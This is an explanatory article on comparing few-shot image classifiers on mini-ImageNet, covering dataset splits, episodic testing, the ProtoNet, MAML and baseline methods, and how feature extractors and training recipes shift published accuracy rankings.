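# Fair comparison of few-shot image classifiers on mini-ImageNet: feature extractors, re-run baselines and confidence intervals

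## How a mini-ImageNet score is produced

Few-shot image classification means sorting images into new classes using only a handful of labelled examples per class, sometimes just one, where an ordinary classifier would use hundreds or thousands. A few-shot classifier can do better than guessing because its designers have already trained it on many images from other classes. Most systems have two parts. A feature extractor, or backbone, is a neural network that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers). An adaptation method turns a few labelled vectors into a classifier for the new classes. Researchers rank these systems by their average accuracy on many small test problems, and the dataset mini-ImageNet is one of the most common sources of these problems.

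### The dataset

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues introduced mini-ImageNet in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) as a small stand-in for ImageNet, a photograph collection so large that experiments on it took serious engineering. Mini-ImageNet has 60,000 colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, 600 from each of 100 ImageNet classes. It fits in a computer's memory, so researchers can try out ideas quickly. Vinyals and colleagues trained on 80 of the classes and tested on the other 20.

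Most later work uses a second version of the dataset, from *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning* (Ravi and Larochelle, 2017). It has 64 base classes for training, 16 validation classes for choosing settings such as when to stop training, and 20 novel classes for the final test. No class belongs to more than one group. Each class has 600 images, which gives 38,400 images for training, 9,600 for validation and 12,000 for testing. The two versions have the same name and size, but Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) point out in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* that Ravi and Larochelle's 100 classes are a different set. Scores in the 2016 paper are therefore not directly comparable with later ones.

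### One task, worked by hand

A mini-ImageNet test consists of many small tasks, also called episodes, which rarely involve all 20 novel classes at once. In an N-way k-shot task, a program draws N novel classes at random and then k labelled images from each. These N × k images form the support set. The program then draws more images from the same classes as the query set, hides their labels and checks the system's answers against those labels. The two standard settings are 5-way 1-shot and 5-way 5-shot.

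In a 5-way 1-shot task, the program draws five classes, A to E, with one support image and 15 query images from each. The feature extractor turns each of these 80 images into a vector of 1,600 numbers. ProtoNet, the method of Snell and colleagues, then computes the squared distance from each query image's vector to each of the five support vectors and predicts the nearest class. If the squared distances for one query image were 4.1 to A, 3.0 to B, 5.2 to C, 6.0 to D and 4.7 to E (invented numbers), ProtoNet would predict B. It can also turn the distances into probabilities by taking e^(−distance) for each class and dividing by the sum over the five classes, which gives B about 60% and A about 20%. Accuracy depends only on whether the top class is correct, regardless of its probability.

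If ProtoNet gets 38 of the 75 query images right, its accuracy on this task is 38/75, or 50.7%. One more or one fewer correct image would change the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Random guessing would get about 15 right, or 20%.

Accuracy on a single task is a poor measure of a classifier because it depends so much on luck. Five similar dog breeds are harder to tell apart than five unrelated objects, and one odd support photograph can cause errors across a whole class. There are also too many possible tasks to run them all. Five classes can be chosen from 20 in 15,504 ways, and with 600 images in each class, there are about 1.2 × 10^18 different 1-shot support sets. Researchers therefore average the accuracies over a random sample of tasks.

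Snell and colleagues tested ProtoNet on 600 sampled tasks, with 45,000 query images in total, and reported 5-way 1-shot accuracy of 49.42 ± 0.78% (95% confidence interval). On average, ProtoNet labelled about 37 of the 75 query images per task correctly. In the 5-shot setting, with 25 support images and the same number of query images per task, accuracy rose to 68.20 ± 0.66%.

### Six recurring methods

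Comparisons of few-shot classifiers often include the same six methods. Two of them, the plain baseline and Baseline++, use supervised pre-training, in which researchers train one ordinary classifier on all the base classes and then reuse its feature extractor. The other four, MatchingNet, ProtoNet, RelationNet and MAML, use episodic training, also known as meta-training. The training program draws simulated few-shot tasks from the base classes and, after each task or small batch of tasks, adjusts the network to reduce the error on the query images. Vinyals and colleagues justified this with the principle that training conditions should match test conditions.

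The plain baseline is standard transfer learning. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a feature extractor with a linear classifier for 400 passes through the base images, using cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. They then froze the extractor and, for each test task, fitted a new linear classifier to the support set in 100 small steps. With a small four-layer extractor, the baseline scored 42.11 ± 0.71% in the 5-way 1-shot setting.

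Baseline++ follows the same procedure with a different classifier. A linear classifier scores a class by multiplying the image's vector f with a weight vector w for that class, so the score depends on the length of each vector. Baseline++ divides by both lengths to get f·w / (‖f‖‖w‖), the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It then multiplies the cosine by a learned factor, since values between −1 and 1 are too close together to give confident probabilities. Pre-training with this classifier pulls the vectors of one class towards a common direction, which reduces variation within the class. Chen and colleagues credit the design to earlier papers and say their contribution is to show how well it does as a baseline. Baseline++ scored 48.24 ± 0.75%, six points above the plain version with the same extractor.

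MatchingNet, from Vinyals and colleagues, classifies a query image by a weighted vote in which each support image votes for its own class. A softmax over the cosine similarities between the query's vector and the support images' vectors gives the weights, which sum to one. The network does not need to change at test time. An optional extension, full context embeddings, passes the support set through a recurrent network so that each image's vector depends on the other images in the task. In the original experiments, this extension added around two points of accuracy on mini-ImageNet.

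ProtoNet compares a query with each class's prototype c, the mean of that class's support vectors. The probability of a class is proportional to exp(−‖f − c‖²), where f is the query's vector. Expanding the exponent gives −‖f‖² + 2c·f − ‖c‖². The first term is the same for every class and drops out, which leaves a linear classifier with weights 2c and offset −‖c‖². ProtoNet computes this classifier by averaging, whereas the plain baseline has to fit one. With one support image per class, the prototype is that image's vector, so ProtoNet and MatchingNet are the same method if they use the same distance. Snell and colleagues departed from the matching principle by training on 30-way tasks for the 1-shot test and 20-way tasks for the 5-shot test. They found that harder training tasks gave better accuracy on 5-way tests.

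*Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced RelationNet, which learns its comparison function instead of using a fixed distance as MatchingNet and ProtoNet do. The extractor produces a feature map, a grid of features that keeps the layout of the image. RelationNet stacks the query image's map on a class's map and feeds both to a second, small network of two convolutional blocks and two fully connected layers, which outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training uses a squared-error loss to push the score towards 1 for a matching pair and towards 0 for a mismatch. When a class has several support images, RelationNet adds up their feature maps before stacking.

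MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, adapts the whole network to each task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, look for starting weights θ from which a few steps of gradient descent on the support set produce a good classifier. One such step gives θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the loss on the support set and α is the step size. The training program then measures the loss of θ′ on the query images and changes θ to reduce it. This requires differentiating through a gradient step, which takes a lot of computation. A first-order version leaves out the second derivatives and runs about a third faster. It scored 48.07 ± 1.75%, against 48.70 ± 1.84% for the full method. Chen and colleagues ran the first-order version and list it in their tables as "MAML".

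### Four feature extractors

The other half of the system is the network that produces the vectors. Four of them account for most published mini-ImageNet scores.

| Extractor | Depth | Width (channels) | Usual input in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4 | 4 convolutional layers | 64 in every layer | 84 × 84 |
| ResNet-12 | 12 layers in 4 blocks | 64, 128, 256, 512; a wider version has 64, 160, 320, 640 | 84 × 84 |
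| ResNet-18 | 18 layers in 4 stages | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 224 × 224 or 84 × 84 |
| WRN-28-10 | 28 layers in 3 stages | 160, 320, 640 | 84 × 84 or slightly smaller |

Conv-4 comes from the 2016 paper by Vinyals and colleagues. Each of its four blocks applies 64 small filters, normalises the result, sets negative values to zero and halves the height and width of the feature map. An 84-pixel side shrinks to 42, 21, 10 and then 5, and 5 × 5 positions with 64 channels each give the 1,600 numbers in the worked example. The other three are residual networks, which are easier to train when deep because shortcut connections add the input of a block to its output. In WRN-28-10, "WRN" stands for wide residual network, 28 is the depth, and 10 means that the layers have ten times as many channels as those of the ordinary version. Conv-4 has about 112,000 filter weights, and WRN-28-10 has roughly 36 million.

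Networks listed under the same name can differ. Finn and colleagues used 32 filters per layer on mini-ImageNet to reduce overfitting, which halves the length of the final vector. Sung and colleagues removed the halving step from the last two blocks because their comparison network needs larger feature maps. Both networks have four convolutional blocks, and comparison tables usually list both as Conv-4.

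### A score as a bundle of choices

A table row such as "ProtoNet, 49.42 ± 0.78" depends on a feature extractor, a training recipe, an adaptation method and a test protocol. The first column usually names only the method, and readers tend to credit the method with the whole number. *LibFewShot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a software library with re-implementations of eighteen methods, lists what else commonly differs between papers: the software platform, the extractor, the number of parameters in the classifier, the size of the input images, and whether the test crops each image to its centre. Papers also differ in training extras such as stronger data augmentation. The test tasks differ slightly too. Sung and colleagues used 15 query images per class (75 per task), while Chen and colleagues used 16 (80 per task).

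Published tables sometimes give different methods for the same score. Snell and colleagues report 28.86 ± 0.54% for a nearest-neighbour baseline in the 1-shot setting, citing Ravi and Larochelle. Finn and colleagues cite the same source for this figure but label it a fine-tuning baseline, and give 41.08 ± 0.70% for nearest neighbours. At least one of the two tables has the wrong label.

All this still matters for current research, because new papers continue to report mini-ImageNet scores next to numbers from 2017. Malo, Falcão and Najman (2026), in *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification*, propose a new extractor, Sum12, which processes each image along seven parallel paths with different filter sizes. They keep ProtoNet as the adaptation method and test on 600 mini-ImageNet tasks. They also trained the original ProtoNet extractor themselves,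 and for context they quote ProtoNet scores with larger extractors. One of these, with ResNet-12, comes from *Meta Learning With Differentiable Convex Optimization* (2019). Together with the older papers, this gives seven scores for ProtoNet on 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks:

| Where the score appears | Extractor | Training tasks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Conv-4 | 30-way | 49.42 ± 0.78 |
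| Malo and colleagues, own run | Conv-4 | 30-way | 48.28 ± 0.81 |
| Chen and colleagues, own run | Conv-4 | 30-way | 47.74 ± 0.84 |
| Sung and colleagues, quoted | Conv-4 | 5-way | 46.14 ± 0.77 |
| Chen and colleagues, own run | Conv-4 | 5-way | 44.42 ± 0.84 |
| Malo and colleagues, quoted | ResNet-12 | 5-way | 59.25 |
| Malo and colleagues, quoted | WRN-28-10 | not given | 55.85 |

Every row of the table uses the same adaptation method, yet the scores span almost 15 points. The Conv-4 scores alone span five. Papers have often ranked methods by much smaller margins. For example, RelationNet's published 50.44% is one point above ProtoNet's 49.42%. Extractor size does not explain the whole spread, since WRN-28-10 scores below the much smaller ResNet-12. Those two scores come from different research groups with different training recipes, so readers cannot separate the effect of the recipe from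 that of the network using this table.

How good Sum12 looks also depends on which row it is compared with. It scored 52.81 ± 0.85%, which is 4.5 points above the ProtoNet that Malo and colleagues trained themselves, 3.4 points above the published ProtoNet and 6.4 points below ProtoNet with ResNet-12. Malo and colleagues emphasize the 4.5-point gain because, for that comparison, they trained both extractors with the same random seed and settings.

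## How the feature extractor changes the ranking of methods

A larger feature extractor raises the scores of almost all few-shot methods, but some far more than others, so a method that ranks first with Conv-4 can fall behind others with ResNet-18.

### Six methods at five depths

Chen and colleagues tested this directly. They trained the six methods described above with five extractors: Conv-4, Conv-6 (which adds two convolutional blocks), ResNet-10 (a shortened ResNet-18), ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They kept the optimiser, the data augmentation and the number of test tasks (600) the same throughout. The thirty systems reached the following accuracies in the 5-way 5-shot setting on mini-ImageNet, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.6 to ±0.8:

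| Method | Conv-4 | Conv-6 | ResNet-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 62.53 | 66.42 | 74.69 | 74.27 | 73.45 |
| Baseline++ | 66.43 | 68.09 | 75.90 | 75.68 | 76.16 |
| MatchingNet | 63.48 | 63.19 | 68.82 | 68.88 | 68.32 |
| ProtoNet | 64.24 | 67.33 | 72.64 | 73.68 | 74.65 |
| MAML | 62.71 | 66.09 | 66.62 | 65.72 | 65.90 |
| RelationNet | 66.60 | 64.55 | 70.20 | 69.83 | 69.61 |

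With Conv-4, RelationNet ranks first and the plain baseline ranks last, four points behind. With ResNet-18, the baseline ranks second, with 74.27% against RelationNet's 69.83%. Changing the extractor adds 11.7 points to the baseline but only 3.2 to RelationNet, a difference far larger than the confidence intervals can account for. MAML gains 3.0 points and falls to last place.

The order in the Conv-4 column also depends on how the methods are trained. Chen and colleagues used 5-way training tasks for all the episodic methods in this table. When they trained ProtoNet on 20-way tasks instead, as Snell and colleagues had done, its Conv-4 score rose from 64.24% to 66.68%, level with RelationNet.

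In their abstract, Chen and colleagues conclude that deeper extractors shrink the gaps between methods when the base and novel classes are similar. Their evidence comes mainly from CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. The gap between the best and worst of the six methods, in percentage points, changed as follows:

| Test | Conv-4 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 1-shot | 15.2 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
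| CUB, 5-shot | 15.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 7.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 4.1 | 10.0 | 10.3 |

The conclusion holds in three of the four rows but fails in the last, 5-shot mini-ImageNet, which is one of the benchmark's two standard settings. Even without MAML, the gap grows from 4.1 points with Conv-4 to 6.8 points with ResNet-18, so MAML's poor result does not explain the failure.

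Chen and colleagues attribute the shrinking gaps to reduced variation within classes. On CUB, they found that deeper networks cluster the vectors of each class more tightly, so a method designed to tighten the clusters has less to add. Baseline++ is such a method, and its 5-shot lead over the plain baseline on CUB drops from 15.2 points with Conv-4 to 0.7 with ResNet-18. On mini-ImageNet the same lead drops from 3.9 points to 1.4.

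*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* attributes the growing gap to the difference between base and novel classes, which is larger in mini-ImageNet than among birds. The plain baseline fits a new classifier and can adjust to unfamiliar classes, while MatchingNet and RelationNet rely on comparisons learned from the base classes. The paper tests this explanation by training on mini-ImageNet and testing on CUB, with ResNet-18 and five support images per class. The baseline came first with 65.57% and MAML last with 51.34%. With this one extractor, the gap between the best and worst methods is 3.8 points from birds to birds, 10.0 within mini-ImageNet and 14.2 from mini-ImageNet to birds, as the explanation predicts. The 1-shot gap on mini-ImageNet may have shrunk because the baseline has only one image per class to fit its classifier to.

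Some leads on mini-ImageNet shrink with a deeper network. *Augmented Bi-path Network for Few-shot Learning* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) proposes ABNet, which compares salient patches of two images as well as the whole images. With four-layer extractors, ABNet beats MetaOptNet, the method from *Meta Learning With Differentiable Convex Optimization*, by 5.25 points at 1-shot and 3.26 at 5-shot. With residual networks, the leads are 0.51 and 0.22 points, smaller than the confidence intervals of about half a point on each score. Yan and colleagues suggest that deep features are already good enough for the task. However, the residual-network comparison is less controlled, because ABNet uses ResNet-18 and MetaOptNet uses ResNet-12.

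The depth experiment is also confounded, because depth, shortcut connections and image resolution changed together. Conv-4 took images of 84 × 84 pixels and the ResNets took 224 × 224, about seven times as many pixels. For most methods, the largest jump comes between Conv-6 and ResNet-10, where the type of network changes. Extra depth makes little difference among the three residual networks, and the plain baseline loses 1.2 points between ResNet-10 and ResNet-34.

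A deeper feature extractor can also lower accuracy. In *Revisiting Metric Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2019) trained one method with five extractors and classified each query image by its nearest neighbour. Their 5-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet was 58.69% with AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and about 68% with ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. It fell to 65.32% with ResNet-50, a drop they attribute to overfitting on the training tasks.

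### One image size for every extractor

The comparison that Li and colleagues ran with the LibFewShot library (first released in 2021, revised in 2022) removes the difference in resolution by giving every extractor 84-pixel images. All methods use the same basic augmentation and the same centre crop at test time, and nearly all train for 100 epochs. Each score is an average over 3,000 tasks. Optimisers and learning rates still follow the original papers, with small changes.

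The comparison includes several methods newer than the six above. RFS-simple comes from *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (2020). It resembles the plain baseline, but it scales every feature vector to length one and fits a logistic regression to the support set. R2D2 uses episodic training and fits its classifier by ridge regression, which has an exact solution. RENet combines episodic training with ordinary classification of the base classes. Seven of the methods scored as follows at 5-shot on mini-ImageNet:

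| Method | Training | Conv-4 | ResNet-12 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | supervised | 63.96 | 76.18 | 12.2 |
| Baseline++ | supervised | 65.47 | 75.31 | 9.8 |
| RFS-simple | supervised | 65.88 | 78.88 | 13.0 |
| RelationNet | episodic | 66.76 | 69.25 | 2.5 |
| R2D2 | episodic | 67.29 | 74.61 | 7.3 |
| ProtoNet | episodic | 68.56 | 74.20 | 5.6 |
| RENet | both | 74.14 | 79.90 | 5.8 |

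ProtoNet beats RFS-simple by 2.7 points with Conv-4 and loses to it by 4.7 with ResNet-12. The reversal that Chen and colleagues found therefore does not depend on larger images. In this selection, all three supervised methods trail all three episodic ones with Conv-4 and lead them with ResNet-12. This pattern does not hold throughout the full table, where MAML, an episodic method, scores 64.92% with Conv-4, below RFS-simple. Li and colleagues suggest that the choice of comparison function matters more when the features are weak.

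RENet scores highest in this group with both extractors, so some rankings stay the same when the extractor changes. Its extra use of the base-class labels complicates the comparison, because such training choices alone can change a score by several points.

The ranking can also reverse between extractors of similar size. In LibFewShot, ResNet-12 has about 12.4 million parameters and ResNet-18 about 11.2 million. ProtoNet scores 74.20% against the plain baseline's 76.18% with ResNet-12, but leads by a small margin with ResNet-18, scoring 75.16% against 74.44%.

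Switching to a different family of networks has larger effects. Li and colleagues also trained four methods with Swin-T, a small vision transformer that processes an image as patches and has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-12. When Swin-T replaced ResNet-12, ProtoNet's 5-shot accuracy hardly changed (74.20% to 74.67%), but R2D2 fell from 74.61% to 61.68%, and DN4, which compares local parts of images, fell from 75.26% to 67.46%. ProtoNet went from last to first among these three methods. The transformer needed stronger augmentation and a different optimiser, so the network was again not the only change.

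### Networks that share only a name

ResNet-12, like Conv-4, varies from paper to paper, most visibly in the number of channels. *XtarNet* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrow version that ends in 256 channels, *Meta-Baseline* (2020) uses a medium one that ends in 512, and *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* uses a wide one that ends in 640.

Papers also differ in regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its training images. Dropout sets random individual values to zero during training. DropBlock deletes square patches of the feature map, so the network cannot rely on a single region of the image. *Task Augmentation by Rotating for Meta-Learning* (2020) uses dropout in the first two blocks and DropBlock in the last two.

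| Source | Channels per block | Parameters (millions) | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 64, 96, 128, 256 | about 2.6 | dropout |
| *Meta-Baseline* | 64, 128, 256, 512 | about 8.0 | no DropBlock |
| *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* | 64, 160, 320, 640 | about 12.4 | DropBlock |
| *Task Augmentation by Rotating for Meta-Learning* | 64, 160, 320, 640 | about 12.4 | dropout, then DropBlock |
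| Li and colleagues | 64, 160, 320, 640 | about 12.4 | DropBlock in every block |

The largest of these networks has nearly five times as many parameters as the smallest. *Meta-Baseline* warns in its appendix that wider channels and DropBlock may raise the scores reported in other papers, and it omits both from its own experiments for simplicity.

The effect of width alone may be modest. *Constrained Few-shot Class-incremental Learning* (2022) reports that the 8.0-million-parameter version scored less than one point below the 12.4-million-parameter version on mini-ImageNet. The figure may not carry over exactly to 5-way tasks, because in that experiment new classes arrived in successive sessions and the system had to keep recognising the old ones. A gap of less than a point is small next to the reversals above but comparable to the margins between leading methods. For instance, RFS-simple's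 published 5-shot score is one point above MetaOptNet's (79.64% against 78.63%).

A wider network does not always score higher. At 5-shot, Li and colleagues got 77.57% from DN4 with the narrow ResNet-12 and the original paper's settings, but 75.26% with the wide ResNet-12 and their shared settings. Because the settings changed along with the width, the width alone may not explain the drop.

Tables sometimes list the same score under different networks. Yan and colleagues list RelationNet's published 50.44% under a four-layer extractor with 64 channels in every layer, while the results table in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* lists it under an extractor whose layers have 64, 96, 128 and 256 channels.

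Malo and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 comparison that their extractor, Sum12, differs from the published ProtoNet with ResNet-12 in regularisation, training procedure and training tasks as well as in architecture. Sum12's 5-shot ranking also depends on which published ProtoNet it is compared with. It trails the ResNet-12 version by 6.15 points but leads a version with the much larger WRN-28-10 by 0.73 points.

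### Sharing an architecture or sharing the weights

Methods described as using "the same extractor" may share only an architecture, or they may share trained weights too. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues and in LibFewShot's main table, the methods share an architecture, but each trains its own weights. ProtoNet and RFS-simple both start from an untrained ResNet-12 and end up with different feature vectors for the same photograph. The alternative is to train one extractor, freeze its weights and give every adaptation method the same vectors, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the adaptation method.

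Li and colleagues took the ResNet-12 weights from RFS-simple and tried two classifiers on them, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour rule, each with and without scaling the feature vectors to length one. In the 5-shot setting, all four combinations scored between 77.72% and 78.85%. The nearest-neighbour rule with scaling scored highest, even though it fits no parameters to the support set.

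This result helps explain why ProtoNet trails with ResNet-12. ProtoNet also classifies by distance, and it scored 74.20% with weights from its own episodic training. A similarly simple rule scored more than four points higher with the weights from supervised pre-training, so most of RFS-simple's lead over ProtoNet seems to come from how the extractor was trained, and very little from logistic regression. The choice of classifier matters more at 1-shot, where scores range from 56.74% to 61.61%. Most of that range comes from scaling the vectors.

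Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea on a much larger scale in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*. They asked whether the ranking of adaptation methods stays the same however the extractor was trained, and whether the ranking of training methods stays the same whichever adaptation method follows. If both hold, researchers can look for the best training method and the best adaptation method separately and then combine them.

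Their definition allows for sampling error. Let A(a, i) be the average accuracy of training method a with adaptation method i, and let c(a, i) be the half-width of its 95% confidence interval. Training method a ranks no higher than b if

A(a, i) − c(a, i) < A(b, i) + c(b, i)

for every adaptation method i. In words, a may beat b with some adaptation methods, but never by so much that the two intervals separate. Luo and colleagues define an order among adaptation methods in the same way. They call training and adaptation "uncorrelated" if every pair of training methods and every pair of adaptation methods can be put in order by this rule. The test is lenient, because small reversals do not count against it.

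The main results table from Luo and colleagues pairs 25 trained extractors with eight columns of adaptation methods. The extractors range from Conv-4 networks trained on mini-ImageNet to large networks trained on outside data, such as CLIP and DINO. The 5-way 5-shot test tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets from different domains, with 2,000 tasks per dataset. Luo and colleagues report that the rankings of extractors and of adaptation methods both held throughout.

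They repeated the experiment on mini-ImageNet with eleven extractors. The table gives some of the 5-shot results, all with ResNet-12. IER is a stronger supervised method. Fine-tuning updates the whole trained network on the support set.

| Training method | Nearest class mean | Logistic regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 74.99 ± 0.5 | 75.46 ± 0.4 | 79.62 ± 0.2 |
| MetaOptNet | 77.69 ± 0.4 | 78.09 ± 0.5 | 81.44 ± 0.2 |
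| Supervised, cross-entropy | 79.97 ± 0.4 | 80.01 ± 0.5 | 80.84 ± 0.2 |
| IER | 82.80 ± 0.3 | 83.71 ± 0.3 | 84.02 ± 0.2 |

The general pattern supports analysing training and adaptation separately. IER training is best in every column, ProtoNet training is worst, and fine-tuning is the best adaptation method in every row. In the 1-shot results, the adaptation method hardly matters. With the cross-entropy extractor, all seven adaptation methods score between 62.53% and 63.46%, while switching from ProtoNet to IER training adds about six points with the nearest-class-mean rule. Luo and colleagues scaled the vectors of all their models, which may be why they found less variation at 1-shot than Li and colleagues did.

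The strict claim, however, fails on mini-ImageNet. Cross-entropy training beats MetaOptNet training by 2.3 points with the nearest class mean but loses to it by 0.6 with fine-tuning. The confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. With fine-tuning, MetaOptNet's lower end is 81.24% and the cross-entropy model's upper end is 81.04%. Neither training method therefore ranks above the other under the definition. Luo and colleagues write that all their results lead to the same conclusion, but their mini-ImageNet table supports a weaker one, that large differences between training methods usually keep their direction and small ones may not.

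The gap between two methods can change even when their order stays the same. Cross-entropy training beats ProtoNet training by 5.0 points with the nearest class mean, but by only 1.2 points with fine-tuning.

Luo's Conv-4 results also disagree with LibFewShot's. In Luo's results, using the nearest class mean, an extractor trained with cross-entropy scores 67.93% at 5-shot and one trained with ProtoNet scores 63.67%. In LibFewShot, ProtoNet leads all three supervised methods in the table above. The training recipes differ, and LibFewShot's ProtoNet scores almost five points more than Luo's. ProtoNet's advantage with small extractors thus depends on how well it is trained, whereas supervised training leads with ResNet-12 in both studies.

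Giving every method the same starting weights can also expose a flawed comparison. TSA and eTT fine-tune only part of a network, on the theory that full fine-tuning overfits a small support set. According to Luo and colleagues, the papers that proposed these methods tested them with strong extractors but copied the scores for full fine-tuning from an older benchmark. Luo and colleagues gave all the methods the same starting weights and tuned separate learning rates for the extractor and the classifier. On Meta-Dataset, full fine-tuning then scored higher than the partial method with 23 of the 24 extractors that allowed the comparison.

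Two newer studies apply similar controls to large pre-trained networks. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) compares eTT, LN-Tune (another partial method) and a new classifier, the MIV-head, on two vision transformers of the same type, one supervised and one self-supervised (trained without labels). Averaged over eight datasets, the MIV-head comes first on both networks (77.5% and 81.5%), followed by eTT (76.6% and 81.3%) and LN-Tune (76.0% and 80.9%). Changing the network changes each method's average accuracy by four to five points, several times the difference between methods. The order is less stable on single datasets. On MSCOCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, the MIV-head comes first with the supervised network and last with the self-supervised one.

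*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) covers methods for adapting models of images and text. CoOp and CoCoOp, which learn a text prompt from the support set, average 66.8% and 64.4% over ten datasets, below the unadapted model's 69.3%. Simple fine-tuning beats all the specialised methods in the comparison. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' 2023 finding on fine-tuning, but contradicts claims in some of the specialised methods' own papers, which were based on older benchmarks.

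### What a shared extractor cannot test

Comparing methods on a shared architecture tests each method as a whole. If ProtoNet loses to RFS-simple, the result alone does not show whether the episodic training or the distance rule is responsible. The result also holds only for the network tested. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the plain baseline ranked last with Conv-4 but second with ResNet-18. The full systems can also differ in size despite sharing an architecture. With LibFewShot's ResNet-12, RelationNet has 23.5 million parameters, including its comparison network, while ProtoNet has 12.4 million.

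Shared weights isolate the adaptation method but remove anything a method contributes during training. On frozen weights, ProtoNet is only the nearest-class-mean rule, and MAML loses the initialization it is designed to learn. Luo and colleagues had to leave out methods that learn extra components alongside the extractor, because those components do not exist for the other extractors. They propose training the missing components separately on each frozen extractor and expect the rankings to hold, but they have not tested this. TSA works only with convolutional networks and eTT only with vision transformers, so the two cannot be compared on the same extractor.

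How the extractor was trained also matters, because training can suit it to a particular adaptation method. When Chen and colleagues kept the ResNet-18 features from episodic training and fitted a new classifier for each test task, MatchingNet improved, but ProtoNet sometimes got worse when the base and novel classes were similar. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between training and testing. Luo and colleagues found no such drop with their ProtoNet extractor, on which logistic regression scored slightly higher than the nearest class mean.

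Because of these limits, it is fair for some methods to use their own extractor. Sum12's contribution is the extractor itself, so requiring ResNet-12 for every method would leave nothing to test. Other methods, like RelationNet, need larger feature maps than the standard Conv-4 gives. For ABNet, Yan and colleagues removed two of the four halving steps, which left maps of 19 × 19 positions instead of 5 × 5. Such a change can be part of a method's design, but it can also improve the features for any method. To separate these effects, researchers can run the older method with the new extractor and the new method with the old one. Malo and colleagues ran ProtoNet with Sum12, so the 4.5-point gain can be attributed to the extractor under that training recipe. Sum12 may not help RelationNet or the plain baseline as much, since the gains from Conv-4 to ResNet-18 were uneven.

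## How training schedules, augmentation and extra labels move the score

With the same feature extractor, changes to the training recipe can move a mini-ImageNet score by as much as eight points. The recipe covers the length of training, the image augmentation, the design of the training tasks and the labels used.

### How long to train

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the supervised methods got much more training than the episodic ones. The plain baseline and Baseline++ went through the 38,400 base images 400 times, or about 15.4 million image views. For the 5-shot test, the episodic methods trained on 40,000 tasks, each with 25 support and 80 query images, or 4.2 million image views. With 16 images per batch, the supervised methods made 960,000 weight updates, while the episodic methods made at most 40,000.

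LibFewShot's shared recipe, by contrast, shows episodic methods more training images than supervised ones. Nearly all methods train for 100 epochs, but an epoch of episodic training consists of 2,000 tasks. The table assumes that each LibFewShot task has 15 query images per class and that the supervised methods make ordinary passes through the base images.

| Comparison | Training | Calculation | Image views (millions) |
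|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | supervised | 400 × 38,400 | 15.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | episodic, 1-shot | 60,000 × 85 | 5.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | episodic, 5-shot | 40,000 × 105 | 4.2 |
| Li and colleagues | supervised | 100 × 38,400 | 3.8 |
| Li and colleagues | episodic, 5-shot | 200,000 × 100 | 20.0 |

ProtoNet with Conv-4 scored 4.3 points higher at 5-shot in LibFewShot than in Chen and colleagues' comparison, and more training may be part of the reason. But the plain baseline also scored 1.4 points higher in LibFewShot, despite training on a quarter as many image views. Other settings differ between the two studies, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the amount of training.

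Training every method for the same number of epochs is not an obvious standard, because episodic training draws tasks at random and has no natural epoch. About 366 of Chen and colleagues' 5-shot tasks contain as many images as one pass through the dataset, so LibFewShot's epoch of 2,000 tasks is a convention. Using the same number of tasks doesn't work either, because supervised training has no tasks.

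Methods could at least be given the same number of image views, but a view contributes differently to training in each method. In supervised training, every image contributes an error over all 64 base classes, whereas in a 5-way task only the query images contribute an error, and only over five classes. MAML also runs the support images through the network again at every adaptation step, so it needs more computation for the same number of views.

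Another option is to train every method to convergence, where further training brings no improvement. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a fair comparison as one with the same architecture and optimiser and all models trained to convergence. With a small network of 32 filters per layer, supervised training on mini-ImageNet took 1,000 epochs, or about three hours on one GPU. MAML took 100,000 updates with eight tasks each, or about 30 hours on four GPUs, which is roughly 40 times as many GPU-hours. The supervised model scored 60.1 ± 1.4% and MAML 62.4 ± 1.6%. With ResNet-12, supervised training took 186 epochs and 41 hours, and Miranda and colleagues estimate that MAML took one to two weeks on a single GPU.

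Convergence is also hard to define, because training error can keep falling while accuracy on unseen classes gets worse. *Meta-Baseline* follows supervised pre-training with episodic training. When *Boosting Meta-Training with Base Class Information for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) tracked this second stage on mini-ImageNet, accuracy on the validation classes rose for a few epochs and then declined, so training longer would have lowered the method's accuracy. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. For ProtoNet with Conv-4 at 5-shot, that checkpoint came after 24,600 of the 40,000 tasks, so a larger budget with the same settings might not have helped. The other three episodic methods peaked near the end, between 35,300 and 37,100 tasks, so a longer run might have raised their scores.

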